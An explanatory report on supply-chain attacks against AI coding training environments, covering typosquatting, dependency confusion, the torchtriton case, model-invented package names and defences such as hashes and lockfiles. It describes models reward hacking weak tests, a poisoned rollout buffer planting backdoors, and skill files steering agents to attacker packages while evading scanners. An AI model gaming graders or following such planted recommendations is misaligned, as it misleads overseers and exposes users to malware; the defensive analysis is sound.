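# Compromised open-source dependencies in AI training environments, and what the xz backdoor taught

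## How outside code gets into a training environment

A software supply-chain attack reaches a computer through software that its owner chose to install. The attacker alters a component that many people download, often a free open-source package maintained by a few volunteers, and every machine that installs the altered version may run the attacker's code. Organisations that train AI models to write software face this risk because they let the models work inside thousands of copies of real software projects, and each copy includes the packages that the project needs.

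The model is trained by reinforcement learning. It attempts a task, a program called the grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The training environment is the software in which the model acts. It consists of the task, the grader and a sandbox, which is an isolated container or virtual machine where the model's commands run. The score is called the reward, and one complete attempt at a task is called a rollout.

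### One coding task, from instruction to reward

Harbor is a framework for evaluating and training AI agents, made by the team behind the benchmark Terminal-Bench. Its public task format is a convenient example. According to Harbor's *Task Structure* documentation page, a task is a folder with an instruction, a configuration file, a test script and usually a Dockerfile. The program Docker follows the steps in a Dockerfile to build an image, a frozen file system from which it can start any number of identical containers.

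Suppose the folder concerns a small Python library whose date parser fails on 29 February. The image holds the library's source code and the packages it needs, and the instruction describes the bug. The model receives a command line inside a container, reads the code, edits a file, perhaps runs the parser to check the fix, and stops. Harbor copies the tests into the container only after the model has stopped, and then starts the test script. The script runs pytest, a widely used Python test runner, and checks its exit code, the number a program returns to the operating system when it ends. If the exit code is zero, meaning the tests passed, the script writes a 1 into a reward file. Otherwise it writes a 0.

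Research groups use much the same rule. In *SWE-World* (2026), a paper on training coding agents without Docker, the reward equals 1 if and only if all the required unit tests pass. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the common division of those tests into "fail-to-pass" tests, which fail on the original code and must pass after the repair, and "pass-to-pass" tests, which passed before and must still pass. The median task in its collection has 2 fail-to-pass tests and 68 pass-to-pass tests, so about 70 results are reduced to a single pass-or-fail reward. The process that computes this reward has loaded the test runner, the library under repair and whatever packages these two import, and code from any of those packages runs with the same permissions as the tests.

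The training program runs outside the sandbox. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers a library for training language models, describes the cycle for Harbor tasks. For each rollout, the program starts a fresh sandbox, gives the model the instruction, passes the model's commands into the sandbox, runs the grader once at the end and reads the score.

Training uses more coding tasks than anyone writes by hand. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-Env*, built 45,320 coding environments from more than 12,800 GitHub repositories for about $891,000, using AI agents to write the Dockerfiles and grading scripts. Zhao and colleagues produced 100,000 tasks in a similar way. Their agent starts in a basic container with a copy of the repository, reads files such as the README to infer what the project needs, and installs packages until the project works. A language model then condenses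 the commands into a Dockerfile. Each environment's package list therefore comes from files that strangers wrote, as interpreted by an agent trying to make the project run. Fu and colleagues accept an environment only if the tests fail before the known fix and pass after it, and another agent looks for shortcuts such as hard-coded exit codes. These checks test whether the environment works, so a package that copied a password without affecting the tests would pass them.

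### Registries and dependency graphs

Most of the packages come from registries, which are public servers that package managers download from. PyPI is the registry for Python, and npm is the one for JavaScript. Publishing on either takes little more than an account. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) reports that npm had more than 3 million packages in September 2024.

A project's direct dependencies are the packages it names itself. Its transitive dependencies are the packages that those require, directly or through other packages. Together they form the project's dependency graph, which is usually much larger than the list of direct dependencies. In one study, He and colleagues measured the dependency graphs of 41,516 popular npm packages and a sample of popular GitHub repositories that use npm. They counted the packages that a finished product needs separately from the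 full set, which also includes development tools such as test runners.

| Median number of dependencies | npm packages | GitHub repositories using npm |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, finished product only | 3 | 11 |
| Direct, with development tools | 10 | 23 |
| Transitive, finished product only | 11 | 150 |
| Transitive, with development tools | 253 | 848 |

A training environment has to run the tests, so the rows that include development tools are the closer guide. But those rows describe JavaScript, which has unusually many dependencies. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) gives a median of 683 dependencies for JavaScript repositories that record their full graph, compared with 19 for Python. *PyPitfall* (2025) reports an average of 129.6 transitive dependencies per PyPI package, but it counts a package again each time it recurs in the graph. The date-parser task would probably bring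 in dozens of Python packages, plus the system packages in its image.

Installing a dependency can run its code. When a Python package arrives as source, the installer pip builds it, and the build can run a script that the publisher wrote. Packages on npm can declare scripts for the installer to run, and Debian Linux system packages can include scripts that run with administrator rights. A ready-built Python package skips the build step, but it can install a start-up hook, a file that Python runs every time it starts, even if no program imports the package. A package five levels down the dependency graph can do the same things as one that the project lists directly.

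### The points of entry

**The base image.** Most Dockerfiles build on an existing image. Fu and colleagues start from a public image that combines Debian with the package manager conda, and everything in that image enters the environment unexamined. Their recipe also redirects both the system installer and pip to Alibaba Cloud's copies of the public servers. The connection for pip is unencrypted, and a setting tells pip to accept this. Anyone using the environment therefore also has to trust the operator of the copy and anyone able to interfere with the connection to it.

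**System packages.** The sample Dockerfile in *daVinci-Env* next installs a C++ compiler from Debian's package repository. Docker runs such steps as root unless the Dockerfile changes the user. The 2024 xz backdoor was also in a system package, a compression library that most Linux systems include.

**Language packages at build time.** The same Dockerfile then installs the packages on the project's own list, the project itself, pytest with no version given, and the package manager poetry in any version from 1 up to 2. Fu and colleagues instruct their exploring agent to record the exact versions of a project's dependencies, but in this example pytest, which decides the reward, is installed in whatever version the registry offers that day. The image is then frozen. If a malicious release stayed on PyPI for three hours, only images built in those hours would contain it, but they would keep it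 until somebody rebuilt them. Zhao and colleagues build environments for at most ten code changes per repository and run the rest in the nearest existing one, so several tasks would use a single bad image.

Some outside packages enter the container with the agent program, the software that turns the model's output into commands. Harbor can install that program inside the container with the ordinary system and Python installers, and the network limits for the model's working phase do not cover this earlier step. The model installs other packages itself. The sample configuration in Harbor's *Network Policy* lets the model reach PyPI while it works. The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes a more guarded setup at OpenAI, where research containers for both training and evaluation gave models a tool for installing packages from mirrors inside the company. A mirror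 keeps the containers away from the public registry, but it still passes on any malicious release it copies from there unless somebody filters or delays incoming packages.

*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested coding agents that read a project's set-up instructions and run the installer on their own. The agents were far better at noticing a suspicious package name than a suspicious download source, and models that had installed an attack recognised it when asked about it. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on real GitHub issues, each container ran without a network, so the model could use only what was already in the image. This stops the model from downloading compromised code during a run, but it doesn't secure the earlier entry points.

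Outside code can also enter when the grader downloads packages. Harbor's documentation says that the test script "should install test dependencies", and its sample script runs pytest, with no version specified, through uvx, a command that downloads a Python program if necessary and runs it immediately. Each rollout starts in a fresh sandbox, so the grader would download pytest every time it ran unless the image already held a copy. A hostile release of pytest, or of something pytest depends on, could therefore be running beside the reward file within minutes of publication, without anyone rebuilding the image. This looks like the most dangerous entry in the example, because the code arrives last and runs closest to the reward. The network example above avoids the problem by cutting the grader off from the internet, and *Verify Harbor tasks in a separate sandbox* (Harbor, 2026) introduced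 graders that run in their own container with their packages already built in.

Outside code can enter through the libraries of the training program. TRL and Harbor are both PyPI packages, and both run outside the sandbox, as do the libraries that load the model and generate its text. The machines they run on typically hold the model's weights, the rewards of every rollout and the access keys for renting sandboxes. Isolating the sandbox does not protect these machines from code that already runs on them. People also do not read this code much. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* that practitioners treat standard reinforcement learning components as black boxes, partly because small changes to them can spoil training.

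### What an attacker could want

An attacker's simplest aim is to steal credentials such as passwords, access keys and tokens. Harbor's sample configuration gives the grader an API key, and agent programs commonly need a key for the company that serves the model. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) cites a 2022 case in which a compromised dependency of PyTorch, the machine learning framework, gave attackers a way to copy SSH keys, the files developers use to log in to other machines. An attacker who wants credentials needs the code to run only once, at almost any of the entry points, with some route to the internet.

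Altering rewards requires more of the malicious code, which has to run next to the grader or inside the training program long enough for the model to learn from the false scores. But the code needs no outside connection, so a sealed network would not stop it. The evidence that this can work comes from the laboratory. Vyas and colleagues trained agents on six Atari games using a malicious version of the rollout buffer, the component that stores attempts and rewards until the model learns from them. The altered buffer planted a hidden behaviour in the agents by changing rewards and observations. Atari agents are very different from language models that write software, but many training programs have a similar component.

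An attacker may also want to persist, keeping a foothold after the original package is gone. A container that lasts for one rollout is a poor place to do this. An image is better because every later container starts from it, and a build server or the machine that runs the training program is also better. An attacker can also persist through the training process. Vyas and colleagues point out that retraining from scratch, even with a new model architecture, does not remove their backdoor as long as the altered component stays in place.

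### Subverted packages and gamed graders

A model can also collect an unearned reward without an attacker's involvement. In the date-parser task, it might write a special case that returns the right answer for the one date in the tests and leave every other leap year broken. The grader is intact, but the tests are too weak to catch the error. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is common. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) executed 873 recorded attempts from one coding model's training data and found that 19.4% passed their tests with a change that behaves differently from the true fix on a case the task describes. Fu and colleagues give an example from a real repository, where the task requires checking a code version's full identifier but the tests accept a check of only the first seven characters.

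A compromised package can produce a false reward even when the tests are excellent, because a third party altered the code before the model made its first edit. The training records can look the same as they do when the tests are weak, with a reward of 1 for a bad repair, but better tests fix only the weak grader. In a borderline case, the grader shares the model's container and the model tampers with the installed test runner, so the grader is compromised although every package arrived clean. One way to tell these cases apart is to run the same repair through a fresh copy of the grader, built from packages that somebody has checked. A weak test will accept the repair again, whereas a score that came from tampered code should change.

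## Packages installed under the wrong name, from 2016

The command `pip install requests` specifies only a name, and pip installs whatever the registry holds under that name. A developer who types the command expects code from the maintainers of the popular requests library. Anyone with an email address can register an unclaimed name on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads. In *Supply chain attacks are exploiting our assumptions*, the security firm Trail of Bits describes two expectations that developers rarely think about, that they are getting the package they meant and that its maintainers published it. Both depend on the belief that a package's name identifies its author, and a student's experiment in 2016 showed how unreliable that belief was.

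### Typosquatting

Typosquatting means publishing a malicious package under a name that people easily mistake for a popular one. Nikolai Tschacher tried it with harmless packages for his bachelor's thesis at the University of Hamburg. *Typosquatting package managers* (Tschacher, 2016) describes how he uploaded 214 packages to PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, in late 2015 and early 2016. He thought of some misspellings himself, such as coffe-script for coffee-script. An algorithm produced 166 of the names by altering letters, according to Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code*. Others were unregistered names of modules that come with a programming language, such as Python's urllib2.

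Each package contained a small program that ran during installation, warned the user about the likely mistake, and sent the machine's IP address, operating system and user rights to a university server. The server received reports from 17,289 different IP addresses, 15,221 of them through PyPI. This is only a rough count of computers, since a whole office can share one address and a laptop can use several.

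Tschacher counted 8,552 machines on which the program ran with administrator rights. He gives the share as 50% in one place and at least 43.6% in another, because 8,552 is 49.5% of the addresses but 43.6% of the 19,603 separate interactions in his logs. Edge (2016) notes in *Typosquatting in package repositories* that package managers often require these rights, which helps to explain the high share. Some of the machines had .gov and .mil addresses.

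Many of the installations did not come from typing errors. The average package received 92 installations, but urllib2 received 3,929 in almost two weeks. The people who installed it had spelled the name correctly but wrongly believed they needed to fetch it from PyPI. The package bs4 had the most installations per day. Programs import the library Beautiful Soup as bs4, but PyPI lists it as beautifulsoup4. Meyers and Tozer reached a similar conclusion from attacks on PyPI between 2017 and 2020 in *Bewear! Python Typosquatting Is About More Than Typos*.

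Tschacher also collected past installation commands from 1,454 machines and looked for package names that did not exist on PyPI. He found "git" on 90 of them and "scikit" on 89. An attacker could register such names, read the command histories of the new victims and find more names to register, so the attack could spread like a worm. Attackers can now also collect such names from language models, without infecting anyone first.

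Criminals used the simpler version on a large scale. Trail of Bits mentions a 2023 campaign with 900 look-alikes of 40 popular PyPI packages, and a 2024 campaign with 500 malicious packages. Registries and package managers responded with spelling checks. The basic kind counts the letters that differ between a new name and an existing one, and raises so many false alarms that people have to review the results by hand. TypoGard, a tool for npm, looks for particular typing mistakes, such as swapped letters, repeated letters and neighbouring keys, and concentrates on names close to popular packages. The Rust registry, crates.io, uses a version of it and has caught several malicious packages. A spelling check would not have caught urllib2 or bs4, since neither was a misspelling.

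### Dependency confusion

In dependency confusion, the installer fetches a correctly named package from the wrong place, whereas typosquatting relies on somebody getting the name wrong. Dependency confusion affects organisations that keep private packages on their own server and take everything else from a public registry.

Suppose the grader in the date-parser task imports a private package of helper functions, now at version 1.4. A vulnerable build goes like this:

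1. The build machine runs pip with the option `--extra-index-url`, followed by the address of the private server. PyPI remains the main index, meaning the main catalogue in which pip looks for packages.
2. pip asks both servers for the helper package, because the option adds a source without ranking it above or below the other.
3. pip merges the answers into one list and drops any version that does not suit the machine or the project's requirements.
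4. pip installs the highest version left on the list, whichever server offered it.

As long as PyPI has no package with that name, pip can only install the private copy. An attacker who learns the name can publish a package under it on PyPI as version 99. The private server still offers version 1.4, and pip prefers the higher version number, so it installs the attacker's copy. The developer Simon Willison (2021) singled out this preference as what Python programmers most needed to know.

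Alex Birsan, a security researcher, disclosed and named the attack in February 2021. He had found that many companies' internal package names were leaked or easy to guess, and he published his own packages under those names on npm, PyPI and RubyGems. His code ran inside 35 organisations. Malwarebytes' *Researcher's audacious hack demonstrates new type of supply-chain attack* (2021) lists Microsoft, Apple, PayPal, Shopify, Netflix, Tesla, Uber and Yelp among them, and reports that Birsan earned $130,000 in bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of security flaws. At Apple, his package reached several machines on the internal network, according to AppleInsider's *Researcher breaches Apple, Microsoft, and others with installer attack*.

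The disclosure led to more changes in how companies configured their builds than in the installers. Microsoft warned developers (WinBuzzer, 2021), and Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer* explained the problem to users of Composer, the PHP installer. *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of supply-chain attacks, records that organisations repaired their repositories and builds one by one. For pip, the repair was to replace `--extra-index-url` with `--index-url`, which names a single source. Some later tools changed how they choose between indexes. The Python installer uv, for example, stops by default at the first index that has the package.

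CNCF classifies the root cause as closest to negligence, because somebody had misconfigured the package manager. That seems harsh, since the people who wrote the configurations had used pip's own option for adding a server, and its default behaviour led to the unsafe choice. One of the most widely used projects in machine learning made the same mistake 22 months later.

### The torchtriton package, 25 to 30 December 2022

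PyTorch publishes pre-release "nightly" builds for people who want the newest features. In late 2022 the nightly builds for Linux depended on a package named torchtriton, which PyTorch hosted on its own nightly index. An attacker uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the same name.

PyTorch learned of this at about 4:40 p.m. GMT on Friday 30 December. The next day it published a warning telling anyone who had installed the nightly build on Linux through pip since 25 December to uninstall it immediately. The stable releases were not affected. The attacker did not need access to PyTorch's code, accounts or servers. Users installed the genuine PyTorch, which listed torchtriton as a dependency under its correct name, and pip installed the copy from PyPI.

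PyTorch explained that the PyPI index "takes precedence". Willison's description is more exact, since pip compares version numbers across all its sources and the attacker chooses the public copy's number. As PyTorch also notes, a stranger can register a name that exists on someone else's index, and pip will install the stranger's version by default.

The malicious package contained a compiled program that collected:

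- the machine's name, its DNS servers, the current user and the working directory;
- all environment variables, the named settings in which developers often keep access keys;
- the system's lists of known hosts and user accounts;
- the user's Git configuration, everything in the folder that holds SSH keys, and the first 1,000 files in the home directory, provided each file was smaller than 99,999 bytes.

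The program sent all this out in encrypted DNS queries, the requests computers make to look up a website's address. Many firewalls let these through, so a sandbox that blocked web traffic but still allowed DNS lookups might not have contained the program.

During installation, pip only copied the program into the package's folder, and the program ran when other code imported the module triton. PyTorch did not import triton by default, so a user who installed the nightly build and never used triton would have had the file on disk without losing any data. Tschacher's packages, by contrast, had run their code during installation. A fake Rust package, rustdecimal, also delayed its attack in 2022, running its malicious program only when a developer called a particular function. This delay reduces the number of victims, but any scan that watches only the installation will miss the attack. In a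 training environment, the model's own code or the tests could trigger it.

PyTorch replaced the dependency with one named pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat. It also removed every nightly build that depended on torchtriton, and asked PyPI to transfer the old name and delete the malicious version. Users had to clear pip's cache, because pip could otherwise have reinstalled the malicious file from it. A hash check (covered in the next section) would have rejected the malicious package even without the new name.

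The AI Vulnerability Database entry *Compromised PyTorch Dependency Chain* (2023) classifies the case as dependency confusion and lists stages from data understanding to deployment as affected. Renaming the dependency protected PyTorch's users against one impostor package, but did not protect other organisations whose private package names were still unregistered on PyPI.

### Names that models invent

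Programmers now often get package names from language models, and coding agents can install packages themselves. Models sometimes name a package that does not exist. If an attacker registers that name, the next user or agent that follows the same advice installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this "slopsquatting". *Typosquatting in package managers* (2025) treats it as the same problem as mistyped names, because package managers accept whatever name they receive.

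Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues made the first large measurement of package names invented by models in *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They put Python and JavaScript questions to 16 models and generated 576,000 code samples. Half of the questions came from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected package names from installation commands in the answers, by asking the model which packages its code needed, and by asking which packages the task required. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from the January 2024 lists of PyPI and npm packages.

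In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) asked five newer models the same questions in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries in November. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested small models in more programming languages, so its rates are not strictly comparable with the others.

| Models tested | Study | Share of package names that did not exist |
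|---|---|---|
| 3 commercial GPT models | Spracklen and colleagues | 5.2% |
| 13 open models | Spracklen and colleagues | 21.7% |
| 5 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek | Churilov | 3.6% to 5.0% |
| Small DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen models, larger versions | *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* | 18.4% to 27.6% |
| The same families, smaller versions | *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* | 38.2% to 47.9% |

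The gap between the best commercial and open models has closed, with DeepSeek's open model at a rate of 4.8%. It remains wide for small models, which matters here because research groups often train small open models. The lowest rate has barely changed, from 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo in the first study to 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2026.

An attacker can exploit a package name invented by a model only if the name comes up again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. Reinforcement learning repeats the same task many times, so a model with network access could request the same invented name in many rollouts. Those requests would fail until somebody registered the name, and after that each one would install that person's code in a sandbox.

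Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two letters of an existing name, so spelling checks would miss most of them. Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of the distinct names were each invented by only one model. Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented, 54 of which were one letter away from a registered package. These findings are compatible, because a small set of shared names can exist among thousands that only one model invents. The shared names are more valuable to an attacker, because registering one can reach users of several companies' models.

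An earlier version of Churilov's paper reported 127 shared names. Of the names removed in the correction, 26 came from correct import statements in which the module's name differs from the package's name. The researcher's software had mistaken module names for package names, as people did with bs4 in 2016.

Attackers seem to have made little use of these invented names so far. Of 2,282 that Churilov tracked, people registered 25, or about 1%, within six months. At least one carried malware, and Churilov did not inspect the files of 22 others. The list of shared names accidentally became public in April 2026, which allowed a comparison of published and unpublished names. Publication made no visible difference to registrations, but the groups were so small that the comparison could reliably detect only a rise from 1% to about 10.5% or more. The models also suggested at least 23 names that attackers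 had previously used for malicious packages, which adds to the risk.

These rates are for models that answer a question in a single response. Agents that can search the registry might avoid many of the errors, but Churilov did not test any. The questions had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make their rates look too low.

Checking each package name against the registry catches names that nobody has registered, but Spracklen and colleagues explain that a name passes once an attacker has registered it. *PackMonitor* (2026) monitors package names as the model generates them and aims to eliminate invented names. Even if it succeeded completely, it would guarantee only that each package exists.

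Changing the model works better but can make it worse at coding. Spracklen and colleagues retrained a DeepSeek model on its own valid answers, which cut its rate of invented package names from 16.1% to 2.7% but lowered its score on a standard coding test from 51.4% to 25.3%. Asking the model to review the names it suggested did less harm but reduced the rate only to 13.0%.

### Steering an agent towards a package

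An attacker may not have to wait for a model to invent a useful package name. *Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks through "skills", text files of standing instructions that a coding agent loads before it works, such as a project's coding style or preferred libraries. Developers share these files through marketplaces and public repositories. Liu and colleagues altered them so that the agent would recommend a package of the attacker's choosing during ordinary tasks, an attack they call dependency steering.

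One study tested five open models on Python questions collected by Spracklen and colleagues. The models often named the attacker's package when the file they were working with contained a plain recommendation for it. The largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, did so in up to 87.5% of its answers. An automated search for more persuasive wording raised this to between 62% and 100%, depending on the set of questions. With an unaltered file, the same model's highest rate of inventing packages was 3.7%, so a low rate of invented names does not protect against steering. The attack's weakest result was 21%, for the small model Phi-4-mini.

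When the file recommended a misspelling of `requests`, as in old-fashioned typosquatting, most of the models tended to correct it to the real name. The optimised wording overcame this too, with success rates from 61% to 100%.

Liu and colleagues then ran eight security tools over the altered files. Five found nothing, and one gave a low-severity warning. One AI-based auditor detected the attack, as did a tool that runs the skill in a sandbox and monitors its behavior. The researchers used these two tools' reports to rewrite the file for one of the models. The auditor then found no issue, and the sandbox tool lowered its verdict from malicious to suspicious. The attack still succeeded in 65.5% of cases.

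The experiment's design limits what can be concluded about real agents. The researchers switched off the part of their method that rewards inconspicuous wording, so a human reviewer might have noticed these files more easily than the scanners did. They also measured whether the model named the package, not whether it was installed, and they did not focus on commercial agents. The attack failed completely when they removed the package's name from the file or disguised it heavily, so a reviewer who compares every package mentioned in an instruction file with an approved list should catch many such attacks. A plain text search is not enough, because splitting up the name did little to weaken the attack.

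Training environments are exposed to the same trick while they are being set up, when agents such as those of Zhao and colleagues take their package lists from strangers' READMEs. A stranger who recommends a package in a README has much the same opportunity as a skill's author. Agents in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* were fairly good at spotting suspicious names, but an attacker can choose a name that looks ordinary.

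### Remedies that act on the name

An organisation can point its installers at a single package server that it controls. pip then no longer merges two package lists, so it doesn't choose between them by version number. But if the server fetches packages it lacks from PyPI, misspelled and invented names still get through. The server also needs a rule never to fetch private names from outside, or it can confuse public and private packages just as the build machine could. A server that offers only approved packages closes these gaps. Spracklen and colleagues consider such lists blunt and in constant need of updating, but the work may be easier to justify in a training environment, where most tasks need a known set of packages.

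On npm, an organisation can own a scope, a prefix that only it can publish under. Of the 16 npm names that every one of Churilov's models invented, four were in a scope that belonged to somebody else, so an outsider could not have claimed them. An outsider can still register a similar-looking scope. PyPI has no scopes, so Python, the main language of AI training, lacks this protection.

An organisation can register its private names on the public registry before anyone else does, as PyTorch did for its replacement package. Registries can also block names themselves. Churilov sent the original list of shared names to PyPI's security team, which replied that its rules left 41 of them open to registration. The security company Socket judged that outsiders could claim 12 of the 18 npm names. Churilov's whole set of queries cost only about $1,160, and a registry could run the same queries and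 block the invented names they produce. It would have to repeat this for every new model, because most invented names come from only one model.

A build that follows all three practices can still install malicious code if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account and publishes a release to the expected index under the package's trusted name.

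## Version pins, lockfiles, hashes and vendored copies, 2016–2025

The people who build a training environment can decide when new code from a package reaches the environment, even after an attacker has taken over the package's account. Version pins, hashes, lockfiles, vendored copies and fixed container images all restrict a build to code chosen earlier. They differ in how much of the build they cover and how precisely they identify the code.

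### Three attacks on a short list of packages

Suppose the date-parser library has two direct dependencies, cattrs for converting structured data and numpy for arithmetic. cattrs in turn requires attrs, which becomes a transitive dependency. The Python Packaging User Guide's *pylock.toml Specification* locks this same list in its sample file, at cattrs 24.1.2, numpy 2.2.3 and attrs 25.1.0. An attacker could go after the list in three ways:

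- register a look-alike name, such as catrs, and wait for somebody to mistype cattrs;
- take over the account behind cattrs or attrs and publish a new, malicious version;
- leave the version number alone, and change or add a file under a version that people already use.

The table shows how each mechanism fares, assuming that the builders set it up before the attack.

| Mechanism | Look-alike name | New malicious version | File changed or added under an existing version |
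|---|---|---|---|
| Floating range | Gets in | Gets in at the next build | Gets in |
| Version pin on cattrs and numpy | Gets in | Blocked for cattrs, gets in for attrs | Gets in |
| Pins with hashes for all three packages | Gets in if the list already had the wrong name | Blocked | Blocked |
| Lockfile with hashes, enforced | Gets in if the list already had the wrong name | Blocked until somebody updates the lockfile | Blocked |
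| Vendored copy | Gets in if somebody copied the wrong package | Blocked until somebody copies a new version | Blocked |
| Finished container image, fixed by digest | Gets in if the image already contains it | Blocked until somebody rebuilds the image | Blocked until somebody rebuilds the image |

None of these mechanisms corrects a wrong package name. If a developer mistakenly requests catrs, the lockfile records catrs and its hash, and every later build installs the impostor package.

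### Ranges and version pins

Most projects specify a range of versions for a dependency, such as `cattrs>=24.1`, and the installer takes the newest version that fits. Developers call this floating. Bug fixes and security patches then arrive automatically, but so do malicious releases. npm writes a range by default when a developer adds a package. A study by He and colleagues found that floating was still the most common practice on npm in 2023, although developers had been moving towards pins since about 2020.

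A version pin such as `cattrs==24.1.2` tells the installer to take only that version, so the build ignores any 24.1.3 that an attacker publishes. But cattrs depends on attrs, and if the builders' requirements list does not mention attrs, pip installs the newest version that meets cattrs's requirement. An attacker who controls attrs can then compromise the build even though the builders pinned every package they listed.

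Version pins also fail against an added file, because a version on PyPI is a collection of files, usually a source archive and one or more ready-built packages called wheels. Some wheels run anywhere, while others suit only one version of Python on one kind of machine. The thread *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, on the Python packaging developers' forum, cites a release of the cryptography library with 22 wheels and a source archive. pip picks the file that most closely matches the machine. The sample list's wheel for cattrs is general, so if an attacker added a more specific wheel to version 24.1.2, pip would install it on machines it suited. The pin would still match because the version number had not changed.

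PyPI does not let anyone replace a file with another of the same name, a restriction users discussed in the Python mailing list thread *PyPi not allowing duplicate filenames*. An attacker on PyPI therefore has to add a file with a new name. A private package server may not have this restriction, in which case an attacker who gains access could replace an existing file.

### PyPI's 14-day rule

Until July 2026, PyPI accepted new files for versions of any age. The person who opened a forum thread about the problem in January 2024 did not think it a significant danger and called it mostly a quirk of PyPI's design. Another participant pointed out that anyone able to add a file to an old version could already publish a malicious new one. But a new version is visible to everyone who follows the project and misses users who have pinned an older one, while a file added to the version they pinned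 reaches them quietly.

The discussion resumed in March 2026, after attackers had compromised the popular packages LiteLLM and Telnyx. One participant argued that malware authors were by then exploiting every "mutable reference" they could find, meaning any label whose contents can change. A version number on PyPI was such a label, and many users had neither hashes nor lockfiles.

The main objection was that maintainers had good reasons to add files to existing releases. The developers of the library MarkupSafe, for example, added wheels to an existing version whenever a new Python appeared, which saved everyone else an unnecessary upgrade. In PyPI's database, 1,295 projects had added files 14 days or more after a release made since the start of 2025. In a random sample of late uploads since 2021, many of the longer delays came from projects that had first published only source code and added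 wheels later. Of the 15,000 most popular packages, only 56 had published a wheel for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after the release it belonged to.

PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) announced on 22 July that PyPI now refuses uploads to any release older than 14 days. The rule is meant to stop an attacker who has stolen a publishing token or hijacked a project's automated publishing workflow from adding files to old releases. PyPI knew of no case in which anyone had done this, and the only explanation it offered was that attackers had not noticed they could.

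The cattrs 24.1.2 wheel in the sample list dates from September 2024, so under PyPI's rule a thief with the project's publishing token can no longer add a file to that release. A pin to a release from last week is still exposed. PyPI also asks users not to rely on the rule yet, because no standard defines a closed release and no interface lets a program check whether a release is closed. The rule does not apply to private servers, so it does not protect packages that an environment installs from a company's own index if they were published there.

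### Pins with hashes

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from every byte of a file. Builders store the hash of each file they have chosen next to its version number. At each installation, pip calculates the hash of the downloaded file and stops if the two differ, which protects against altered files without any help from the registry. pip recommends SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit hash, and nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

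pip has offered this since version 8.0, released in 2016. According to pip's *Secure installs*, a single hash anywhere in the list switches the check on for everything. Every package must then have an exact version and a hash, including the transitive ones, so a list that leaves out attrs produces an error. This strictness closes the hole that the version pin left. It also means that a hashed list for pip is already a complete lock, at least for one kind of machine. For several kinds, the builders need several hashes per package, since numpy's Windows and Linux wheels are different files.

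Pip's hash-checking mode accepts only hashes from the builders' own list. PyPI also sends a hash with each download link, but pip uses it only to detect damaged downloads, because whoever controls the server could change the file and the hash together. A locally stored hash would have stopped the torchtriton impostor, but a hash from the server would not have.

Builders can weaken pip's hash check. pip installs a list that has no hashes at all unless the builder sets the command-line option `--require-hashes`. Version 26.2 added `--no-require-hashes`, which makes pip check hashes only for the packages that have them. The option is meant for projects that combine hashed packages with code from a local folder or a Git repository, but an attacker then needs only one package without a hash.

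### Lockfiles

A lockfile tool saves people from collecting hundreds of hashes by hand. It works out the dependency graph once, chooses a version of every package in it, and writes the result to a file that later builds read instead of choosing versions again. For the sample list, the tool starts from cattrs and numpy, finds that cattrs depends on attrs, and records the exact files for all three.

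*The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared seven package managers by reading their source code and documentation and trying them on sample projects. All seven record direct and transitive dependencies, and all except Gradle, which Java developers use, also record hashes. A Gradle lockfile therefore pins the version of every dependency but can't be used to detect a changed file.

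The package managers differ more in whether they enforce the lockfile. When the lockfile and the project's own dependency list disagree, Poetry stops with an error. npm's ordinary command, `npm install`, silently overrides the lockfile with versions that fit the project's list, while `npm ci` enforces the lockfile. Pipenv, a Python tool, ignores the locked versions during an ordinary installation and updates the lockfile afterwards. An AI agent that writes Dockerfiles could easily choose `npm install` over `npm ci`, and the environment's tests would pass either way.

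By default, the Python installer uv checks hashes if they are present and accepts packages without them, according to its source code on docs.rs. The `--require-hashes` option makes hashes compulsory and forbids dependencies installed directly from a Git repository, because these have no single file to hash.

Python had no common lockfile format until 2025. Cannon (2024), in *PEP 751*, counted at least five tools with their own solutions and criticised some for insecure defaults, such as leaving out hashes. Python's developers accepted the proposal on 31 March 2025. The format, called `pylock.toml`, requires at least one hash for every wheel and archive it lists. It identifies code from a version control system such as Git by its commit ID, which for Git is itself a hash. The installer installs only what the lockfile lists, after checking each file's size and hash.

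At least one person asked Cannon to make the hashes optional, because their workplace adds internal files to every package and the recorded hashes would never match. Cannon refused, saying this would weaken security too much. Tools have begun to adopt the format. According to Pipenv's *PEP 751 pylock.toml Support*, Pipenv uses the standard file instead of its own when a project has both.

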